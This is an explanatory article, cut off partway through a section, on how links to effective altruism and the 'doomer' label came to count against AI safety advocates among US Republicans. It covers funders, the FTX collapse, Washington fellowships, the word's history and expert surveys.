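# How ties to effective altruism and the word "doomer" came to count against AI safety advocates among US Republicans

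## Effective altruism, AI safety and the people who brought them to Washington

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It began in Oxford around 2009 among philosophers who wanted to know which charities saved the most lives for the money. Within a decade it had become a main source of funds and staff for AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. From 2023 on, Republican members of Congress and their staff, and later the Trump administration, came to treat that connection as a reason to distrust AI safety advocates.

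### The movement and its turn to AI

The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they judge most effective. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) dates the name "effective altruism" to 3 December 2011, when seventeen people involved in a new umbrella body, the Centre for Effective Altruism, chose it.

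Under MacAskill's definition, effective altruists try to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good, and then act on what they find. "Good" means, as a first approximation, wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally, so a stranger abroad matters as much as a neighbour. He presents effective altruism as a project that people can join without believing they have a duty to give. He acknowledges that he chose the wording partly to make the idea acceptable to people with many different moral views. As a founder's account, the definition is a good guide to how the movement's leaders wanted outsiders to understand it.

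In 2016, according to MacAskill, effective altruists protected 6.5 million children from malaria with bednets, spared 360 million hens from cages, and helped make technical AI safety a mainstream part of machine learning research. Many members counted AI safety among their causes because of longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to future generations when they decide what to do now.

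Hilary Greaves and MacAskill made the most ambitious case for it in a paper on what they call strong longtermism. *Summary*, Thornley's digest of the paper for non-philosophers, sets out the arithmetic. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with ten billion lives in each century, the expected number of future people is 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24 once space settlement or digital minds are included. With numbers that large, tiny reductions in the risk of extinction outweigh almost anything else. They estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut the risk of extinction over the next century by about 1 in 2.2 million, which works out at some 200 million extra future lives for every $100. The best charities aimed at the present save about 0.025 lives for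 the same sum.

Greaves and MacAskill think AI should matter even to people who doubt that it is a loss if future generations never exist. A superintelligent system would probably be influential and long-lasting, so the values its makers gave it could shape the lives of whoever does exist.

The objection they take most seriously is fanaticism. It seems wrong to spend $1 billion on a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe when the same money would certainly help many people today. They reply that a rule against such bets also has implausible consequences, and that the real probabilities may not be so small. The second reply matters more for politics than for philosophy, because somebody who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within a few decades at several per cent needs no theory about the distant future to be worried. The people at risk are already alive. Many AI safety researchers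 reason this way, so their case doesn't depend on longtermism.

### Why so few donors paid for so much

The largest of these funders is Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook (GiveWell 2017). Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

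Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky explained why, using the three tests the organisation applied to every cause: how much is at stake, how few others are working on it, and whether money can help. He put the chance of "transformative" AI, meaning a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, at 10% or more within twenty years. He expected the results to be mostly good, with some risk of global catastrophe through misuse or accident. As evidence of neglect, he wrote that only a handful of organisations worked on the problem, most of them connected to effective altruism, and that few of their people had much to do with mainstream machine learning. Elon Musk had paid for most of one grant programme, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale.

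This largely explains the concentration of funding that critics later found suspicious, since a foundation that looks for neglected causes will end up paying for most of the work on those it finds. Karnofsky also saw a danger in his own plan. He wrote that raising the profile of AI risk could contribute to inaccurate media coverage and so bring on premature or counterproductive regulation.

The sums have since grown fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports just over $1 billion for all causes in 2025, so this part of the AI work took about a third. Donors other than Good Ventures gave more than $200 million of the total for all causes.

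Critics and Open Philanthropy largely agree on who funds work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a persistent critic of the field whose work Fortune (2025) reported, traces over $1 billion of this funding to a small circle. She names Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest source. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson disputed that its outlook was one of science-fiction gloom and told Fortune that technology had drastically improved human wellbeing.

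### The collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried did more than anyone to make the movement famous and then to discredit it. According to New Humanist, MacAskill met him in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a physics student at MIT interested in animal welfare, and persuaded him to pursue a high-paying career and give the money away. Bankman-Fried went on to build FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and a fortune that peaked at an estimated $26.5 billion.

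Much of his giving went to the movement's own institutions. MacAskill advised FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund. According to Crary (2023), a philosopher hostile to longtermism, the fund's commitments to groups affiliated with MacAskill included $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, and roughly $7 million in fellowships, prizes and the like. As late as October 2022, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) described a movement that was growing richer, with millions going into new projects and political action committees.

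FTX filed for bankruptcy the next month, and MacAskill and other leaders of the movement condemned Bankman-Fried at once. In November 2023 a New York jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy over billions of dollars in customers' money, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He had been the best-known example of a career path the movement recommended, and outsiders could fairly ask whether a habit of weighing everything by its consequences had made the theft easier to excuse. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, calls him EA's standard bearer and says his conviction damaged the movement's reputation.

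OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and Congress began to take AI seriously the following spring. Many congressional offices therefore first heard of effective altruism as the philosophy of Sam Bankman-Fried, who was under indictment, and only later as the background of some of the people advising them on AI. The movement then dropped out of the news for a while, as Gyauch-Lewis (2026) observes in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, until the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026.

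### The organisations

Open Philanthropy reached Washington mostly through grants to other organizations. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022, places fellows with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy's role in funding these placements later became a controversy of its own. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, studies how AI and other new technologies affect national security. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, became head of RAND in 2022. RAND is a think tank that has done research for the US military since the 1940s, and Open Philanthropy has supported some of its work on AI.

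The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, began inside an Oxford research institute and became a separate nonprofit in 2021. It studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI and trains people for such work. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks, does technical research and advocacy. It is best known for a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

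The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department in November 2023 to test advanced models. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried were early investors. Scribner cites reporting in Time that found deep EA ties among Anthropic's first staff and funders, and adds that neither its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in a network that supports candidates of both parties who favour binding rules for AI.

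The Amodeis' position is a common one. A scientist can take an Open Philanthropy grant, or work beside people who took the 10% pledge, without belonging to the movement or caring about its philosophy. Worry about the dangers of AI is also older than EA. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 about machines that pursue a purpose their makers failed to specify properly. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, became worried late in their careers and from within their own field. Both signed the 2023 statement, as did the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AI companies, universities and governments now employ safety researchers, many of whom have never been involved in effective altruism. The movement has most influenced the independent nonprofits and their funders, the parts of the field that congressional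 staffers were most likely to meet.

### The Republicans

Republicans want quite different things from AI policy. Nicastro (2026), in *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, sorts American conservatives into three camps: sceptics, technology enthusiasts and a moderate middle. He doesn't give national-security hawks their own camp, but they need separate treatment because their interests sometimes align with those of AI safety advocates and sometimes conflict with them.

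The technology right consists of investors and executives allied with Trump, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, who served as the president's AI adviser. They want fast development, light regulation and a single federal law that overrides the states. In Gage's summary, they argue that AI will bring abundance, while regulation protects established firms and helps China. This is the smallest of Nicastro's camps but has by far the most money and the most influence on the administration, according to INODS UNVEIL's *保守系オピニオン誌が分析した「AIで三つに分裂した右派」*, a Japanese summary of his essay. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes candidates who favour strict AI rules.

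The populist right distrusts large technology companies, in part because they removed Trump from their platforms in 2021. Its best-known voices on AI are Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and the broadcaster Steve Bannon. They fear for jobs, children and local communities, and want limits on minors' use of chatbots and on the building of data centres. Their language can be fiercer than any safety institute's. At a debate in Dallas on 9 September 2026, the writer Joe Allen called a data centre an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" (Smith 2026, *AI loses a Dallas debate*). Religious and social conservatives share many of these fears and feel they have lost out inside the coalition. The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* declared their partnership with the technology sector over after one year.

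INODS UNVEIL reports that Sacks and Mike Davis, a conservative legal activist close to Trump, argued in Vice President Vance's office in November 2025. Sacks wanted to eliminate state AI laws, and Davis accused him of bypassing Congress to force AI on the country. Trump then signed an order that targeted some state rules but exempted those on child protection and data centres.

Most Republican members of Congress are closer to Nicastro's moderates, who could also be called free-market conservatives. His example is Senator Ted Cruz of Texas. These moderates favour growth and dislike regulation of any industry, including AI, though they will accept small concessions such as making data centres pay for their own electricity. In 2025, almost every House Republican voted for a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes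 to 1, which suggests that support for the free-market position is widespread but not very strong.

National-security hawks judge AI policy by its effect on American power. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Representative John Moolenaar of Michigan, for instance, want to keep advanced chips out of China, as do many AI safety advocates. The hawks also want the armed forces to have the best systems on the government's own terms, and on this the two groups disagree. William Thibeau, who directs a military programme at the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the systems the government buys must serve "the American people, not some present or future humanity". He wants the government to have the right to audit them, and he prefers models that anyone can download and test, so that the country never depends on a few laboratories.

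None of these boundaries is firm. Nicastro describes the Alliance for a Better Future as a socially conservative policy group and quotes one of its advisers among the sceptics, while Gage lists it as a pro-AI ally of the technology right.

### Four explanations

People give four explanations for why ties to effective altruism and the word "doomer" came to count against AI safety advocates among US Republicans. The most common among critics is that a few donors built a network of fellows, experts and institutes with more influence over AI policy than it should have had. Others say the movement's impartial concern for all of humanity, combined with a willingness to slow technology down, conflicts with a Republican programme of national interest and growth. Many in the movement reply that the label is chiefly a way for companies and investors to defeat regulation they would oppose whoever proposed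 it. The last explanation is that the advocates tied themselves so closely to Democrats and the Biden administration that Republicans had good reason to see them as opponents.

More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions. If Republicans' real objection is to the donor network, they should object to its money even when the recipients oppose new rules. If the label is a way to fight regulation, people should use it often when a bill has a chance of passing and rarely otherwise.

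## Where the word "doomer" came from and whom it was applied to

The word "doomer" predates the debate about AI, and some of the first people to use it applied it to themselves. By 2008 it was in use on internet forums about peak oil, the point at which world oil production would begin its final decline. Many forum members expected industrial society to collapse soon afterwards. Some stored food and learned survival skills, while others had given up hope. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who called himself a doomer, ran a website that advised readers to eat lower on the food chain, adapt their homes and consider not having children.

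In September 2018, users of the message board 4chan began sharing a cartoon "Doomer", a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had stopped trying. He was one of several mocking caricatures with names modelled on "boomer". The word reached a wider public through climate politics. In 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in the New Yorker that people should stop pretending they could prevent a climate catastrophe, and commentators began calling people who agreed with him "doomers". Michael Mann, a climate scientist who wants faster cuts in emissions, criticised a paper that made a similar argument for its "doomist framing", which he thought led to the same inaction as denying climate change.

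In all these settings a doomer was someone who thought it was too late to prevent disaster. The meaning shifted when people began using the word in debates about AI. Most of the new "doomers" were campaigning for laws, treaties or research money because they thought disaster was avoidable, and the people who called them doomers usually wanted less action. According to *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an explainer for newcomers, the fatalism familiar from climate debates is uncommon among people who worry about AI.

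It is unclear who first used the word about AI. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, the essayist Landau-Taylor (2025) says only that the movement's rhetorical opponents coined it. One text that did fit the old meaning appeared in April 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem of making AI safe and might at least aim for "death with dignity". Few others in the field were so bleak, but Yudkowsky was its best-known writer.

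Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online the same year. Its name is a play on effective altruism, and its adherents want AI to advance as fast as possible. They called their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists.

By the spring of 2023, "doomer" was appearing in headlines and was already being applied to people outside effective altruism. That April, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic who traced AI safety's funding, wrote *The AI Doomers' Playbook* for Techdirt. One of her targets was Tristan Harris, who had come to AI from campaigning against social media.

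### Andreessen's essay

On 6 June 2023, a week after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, Marc Andreessen posted an essay of almost 7,000 words called "Why AI Will Save the World". He later told a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). Policymakers were therefore part of his intended audience.

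Andreessen built the essay on an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported bans on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they made money selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe in AI risk, and the bootleggers are people who stand to profit from rules that keep out competitors. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes his prediction that the bootleggers usually win and the Baptists are left wondering what went wrong. On this account, a regulation can be harmful even if everyone who warned of the danger was honest.

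Elsewhere in the essay, Andreessen wrote that professional AI risk researchers are "paid to be doomers". In a passage quoted in Silicon Republic's *A16z's Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults*, he also called the movement a "cult" that had attracted wealthy donors, "including, until recently, Sam Bankman-Fried". The essay appeared in June 2023, seven months after FTX collapsed, and it already combined the main elements of the later Republican attack: the "doomer" label, the donors and FTX. Nothing shows, however, that later critics took them from Andreessen.

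The essay also appealed to an older conservative grievance about content moderation on social media. *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (Gordon, 2023) reports that Andreessen compared guardrails on AI with such moderation and accused "partisan social engineers" of trying to impose their views on AI. Gordon counts the fear that AI will spread hate speech and misinformation among the "doomer" myths that Andreessen attacked. Yet many researchers who studied those harms thought talk of extinction was a distraction. Andreessen had grouped two rival camps together, which gave Republicans who resented Trump's removal from Twitter a reason to distrust both.

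He went further that October in a manifesto, which Fortune covered in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (2023). He listed "existential risk" alongside "sustainability", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" as names for a long campaign against technology. He also argued that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and called those deaths "a form of murder".

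### The headlines

Other outlets soon adopted the word. TheWrap published *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* the week after President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023. The article allowed that the "doomers" might be sincere but said that others were exploiting them, an argument close to the one about Baptists and bootleggers. In March 2024, The Daily Beast published *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, about officials and advisers with ties to effective altruism.

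Salon (2024) instead blamed effective altruism and Rationalism, an overlapping online movement devoted to clearer reasoning, both for promoting the "doomer narrative" and for starting the race to build the technology they feared. The Atlantic later ran a more sympathetic article, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), whose subheading called the warnings "harder to dismiss".

None of these is a conservative outlet. Republican officials adopted a word that journalists of various views already used, either as an insult or as shorthand.

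Writers on the right could also draw on the word's history in climate politics. *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom Are Now Selling You AI Doom*, a newsletter essay, describes AI "doomerism" as "the climate template, reproduced almost line for line". Part of its evidence is that the climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. McKibben was one of hundreds of signatories, many of them computer scientists, so his signature is weak evidence of where the worry came from. But readers who already thought climate scientists had exaggerated would have found the comparison easy to accept.

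### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", a post that Lichtenberg (2025) covered in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*. At this point he was disputing a forecast. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had expected a large step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do whatever humans can. Sacks's White House colleague Sriram Krishnan said the idea that AGI was imminent had now been "effectively proven wrong".

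In *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* (2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely reports responses to this argument from interviews with 20 people who study AI safety or advocate for it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Most of those interviewed had moved their forecasts back slightly but were no less worried. Later events also weakened the argument from GPT-5. By September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were calling for slower development after AI agents hacked outside companies, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO as face of AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

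In November 2025 Sacks shifted his criticism from forecasts to funding. According to Roytburg (2025), *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, he used "Doomer Industrial Complex" to mean a network of groups, financed by effective altruist billionaires, that had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. The phrase recalls President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about a "military-industrial complex" of arms makers and generals with a shared interest in high spending. A LessWrong post, *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode of the All-In Podcast*, attributes a longer version to Sacks, the "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex".

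Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt's map of the field as evidence, along with a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. People disagree about whether the donors' money explains that gap. Weiss-Blatt calls the network "top down". Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the hundreds of organizations on her map were "more fragmented and less sinister" than she and Sacks suggested.

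The new phrase also changed who could be a target. "Doomer" in the older sense described what people expected to happen, while membership in the "Complex" depends on who pays them. It can therefore include an analyst who wants only better testing standards but whose salary comes from an Open Philanthropy grant. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks counts former Biden officials as members, which makes the category more partisan. By September 2026, Trump was calling fears of an AI takeover a "hoax".

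### The organisations

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, made one of the clearest early attempts to attach the label "doomer" to particular groups. In a 2024 article in the online magazine Pirate Wires, he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, and said that "doomers", mostly from the effective altruist community, had led almost all the groups working on AI policy when ChatGPT appeared. He named the Center for AI Safety, the Center for AI Policy and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and remarked on how official and nonpartisan their names sounded.

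Landau-Taylor's list from January 2025 includes the Center for AI Safety and PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023. When journalists used "doomer" in connection with MIRI, they usually applied it to Yudkowsky. The Daily Beast called him a loud voice among "AI doomers", and *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* calls him a "prominent AI doomer". Trump's allies applied the word to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

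| Organisation | Who applied the label | When | What the organisation asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Dean Ball; Landau-Taylor | 2024; January 2025 | That governments treat the risk of extinction as a global priority. It co-sponsored SB 1047, which would have required safety plans, testing and a means of shutdown for the most expensive models. |
| Center for AI Policy | Dean Ball | 2024 | Federal licences for the most powerful models, and legal liability for the harm they cause. |
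| Centre for the Governance of AI | Dean Ball | 2024 | A research institute and not a campaign. Its researchers have proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators and possibly licences. |
| MIRI | The Daily Beast; Wong | March 2024; August 2025 | An international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. |
| PauseAI | Landau-Taylor | January 2025 | A treaty that pauses training of the most powerful general systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. |
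| Anthropic | Trump allies, according to Curi and Caputo | September 2026 | Published safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers, and export controls on advanced chips. |

Only MIRI and PauseAI make a halt or a pause their central demand. Anthropic builds and sells some of the world's most capable models, and MIRI wants an international agreement that would prevent this. Landau-Taylor acknowledges some of these differences, writing that most of the coalition considers a complete halt desirable but impractical. He is a critic of the coalition, so he is a weak source for what its members privately want, but his account fits the demands in the table.

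### Different beliefs under one word

*What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes between the different beliefs that the word is used to describe. Some people, including Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, think extinction is highly probable but still worth trying to prevent. Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%. A much larger group, including many AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies, thinks extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to avoid it. Their estimates are often a few per cent. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, gave 15%.

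Others support testing or reporting rules without having any view on extinction. They may worry about cyberattacks or biological weapons, or think that a powerful product should be checked before it goes on sale. Fortune (2026) describes the "AI doomer mindset" even more broadly, as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually be a net negative for humanity. Judging by the poll that Sacks cited, a good part of the American public might fit that description.

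The Daily Beast called Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots, a "leading AI doomer" who predicted a "50/50" chance that AI would wipe out humanity. In April 2023, Christiano had published an estimate of 20% for the chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. He gave 46% for the broader possibility that humanity would somehow have irreversibly damaged its future by then. Both numbers are alarming, but the label "doomer" obscures the fact that he expected most people to survive. Christiano went on to work on testing models at the government's AI Safety Institute.

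His case also shows that a person's estimate of the risk does not determine which policy they support. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% may prefer careful testing because a pause looks unenforceable, while someone who puts it at 5% may want a pause because that is far more risk than people would accept from any other technology. If both are called doomers, a congressional office can't tell which bill each will ask for.

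### How common concern is among experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some evidence about how many experts share at least part of the worry that the word "doomer" implies is fringe. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that someone gives to an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale before and after reading a short text about AI.

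Some 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. If the percentages refer to the same people, at least a fifth of respondents believed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. Field describes "doomer" and "accelerationist" as name-calling, and neither term fits the people who held both beliefs.

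The sample is small, and nine in ten of those invited did not reply. People who already cared about the subject were probably more likely to answer, so 77% may well be too high. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the study. But they were too few to produce the result by themselves, because even if all of them agreed with the statement about catastrophic risks, roughly three-quarters of the other respondents did too.

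The survey question is a more serious limit, because someone can agree that researchers "should be concerned" while thinking the danger is remote. Field takes probabilities from a much larger survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. Together, the two surveys are good evidence that moderate concern is common among people who work on AI, but not that most experts expect extinction.

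Field also found that respondents who knew less about AI safety research tended to worry less. Only 21% were familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field suggests scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than disagreement. But the correlations were weak, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The randomly assigned short texts were a better test of whether information changes minds, and they had no clear effect.

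### Who accepts the label

Most people called doomers dislike the word. Lovely, who uses it descriptively throughout his article, says many of them prefer to call themselves AI safety advocates. Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in July 2025 that he gets "very angry" when people call him a doomer.

*Some reasons to not say Doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against the word from inside the field. The author says the label turns a belief, which people might revise after seeing new evidence, into an identity they will defend. It also sounds like "boomer", which people use to dismiss someone without an argument. The author had assumed that a doomer was someone who put the chance of catastrophe above about 80%, but heard several other definitions when asking around at a party. The post suggests "AI pessimist" for people who think a bad outcome is likely, and "AI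 concerned" for those who think the chance is high enough to worry about. Some readers objected that they wanted a name for a cluster of beliefs, and that "pessimist" describes only one of them.

Landau-Taylor apologises for the rudeness of "doomer" but says he has no other short, clear name for the movement. He says it first called itself "AI safety", then dropped the name when people with smaller worries, such as biased or offensive chatbots, began to use it. The same thing happened to "AI alignment". Yudkowsky tried "AI notkilleveryoneism", which nobody else was likely to borrow, but it didn't catch on. Some members have since adopted "doomer" themselves for lack of a better name.

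Others reject the label for themselves but apply it to people with more extreme views. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about the dangers of powerful AI, Amodei warned readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about those dangers in a quasi-religious way. Eight months later, Trump's allies were calling him the face of doomerism.

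## The argument that a donor-funded network gained undue influence

David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November 2025. Politico had already reported most of the charge behind that phrase in the autumn of 2023, and in 2024 Senator Ted Cruz based official letters on Politico's articles.

A congressional office with nobody on staff who understands AI may take advice from a fellow, check it against a think tank's report and then invite an outside expert to testify. If the same donor paid for all three, the office may mistake one shared opinion for agreement among independent people. This can happen without anyone breaking the law or acting in bad faith. Critics add that Dustin Moskovitz, the donor they usually have in mind, had invested in Anthropic and so stood to gain from some of the policies his grantees discussed.

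### The Horizon fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans, were helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation, and each of the three had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

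Moskovitz and Cari Tuna fund their foundation, Good Ventures, which makes grants on Open Philanthropy's advice. Some of those grants go to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which selects and trains fellows and helps them find a host, which can be a congressional office, agency or think tank. The host decides whether to take the fellow and assigns the work, while Horizon covers the salary. The placement ends after a year or two, though many hosts then offer the fellow a permanent job.

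Placements in federal agencies are made under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets a university or nonprofit lend an employee to an agency for a limited time. The lender can bear the whole cost, or the agency can reimburse it. Agencies don't have to report these loans to the government's central personnel office, so Congress has no easy way to count them. Lazzaro attributes the placements in Congress to the same act, but the House and Senate also have ethics rules for fellows paid by outsiders.

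Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico that Horizon was a separate entity. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative newswire, he said Open Philanthropy had not played "an active role in screening, training, or placement". He said Horizon had at first run the fellowship as a consultant to Open Philanthropy, until it could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows itself.

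Open Philanthropy's own records show that the separation was recent. In its call for the first applicants, Open Philanthropy offered "policy-focused training and mentorship" and help finding a host. In January 2022 it recorded a grant of $2,869,940, or about $190,000 per fellow, for that year's class of what it then called the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. It later introduced the class, 15 people working on AI or biosecurity, as "our fellows". Levine's statement may still be accurate, since the consultants could have chosen and placed the fellows. But the fellowship started under Open Philanthropy's name and with its money, so critics had good reason to see Horizon as an offshoot of Open Philanthropy.

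Many of the first critics wanted more regulation of AI companies. Politico's reporter wrote that they feared a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrain technology firms immediately, and AI researchers told Politico much the same. Lazzaro treated the fellowships as another case of Silicon Valley buying influence, alongside the industry's lobbying. The Daily Caller News Foundation retold the story for conservative readers, describing the couple behind Open Philanthropy as left-wing and pointing to their donations to Democrats. It used the same facts but accused the donors of serving the left, rather than of helping technology companies escape regulation, as the critics in Politico had.

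### RAND and the executive order

In its next major article, in December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed on 30 October. The drafts were mostly for the order's fourth section, which told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to develop safety standards. That section also required companies building the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests.

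RAND's spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. At an internal meeting that October, Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had said that RAND's analyses "informed" new export controls and a "key executive action" due the following week. That remark appears in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. In 2025 another RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements can all be true if RAND's staff contributed to the order and Matheny did not. RAND and its critics disagree mainly about how much the staff contributed.

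Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI and other emerging technologies. This was a modest share of RAND's annual revenue, which is hundreds of millions of dollars and comes mostly from the US government, but it was a large sum for RAND's small AI programme.

### The House Science Committee's letter

On 14 December 2023, the day before Politico published its article on RAND, six members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about the new AI Safety Institute. Three were Republicans (Frank Lucas, Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte) and three were Democrats (Zoe Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Valerie Foushee). Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) said Lofgren led the group.

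The institute was about to pay outside researchers, and the members wanted it to award the money openly. The Office of Rep. Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) quotes them as writing that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not benefited from revision after expert criticism, and that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. The members warned that good tests for successive generations of language models could take years to develop, and told NIST not to rush. They asked for a briefing and said they expected grant recipients to meet the same standards as other federally funded scientists.

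Foushee's announcement, including the passages it quotes, mentions neither RAND nor effective altruism. The word "self-referential" resembles the complaint about a closed network, since people with the same funder may well cite one another. But the members were describing a scientific weakness that outside review could correct. Their letter is good evidence that well-informed members of both parties doubted the quality of the field's research, but not that Republicans objected to effective altruism.

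### Senator Cruz's letters

Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Democratic-controlled Senate Commerce Committee, took up the argument in July 2024. He wrote to the Commerce and Transportation departments, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*.

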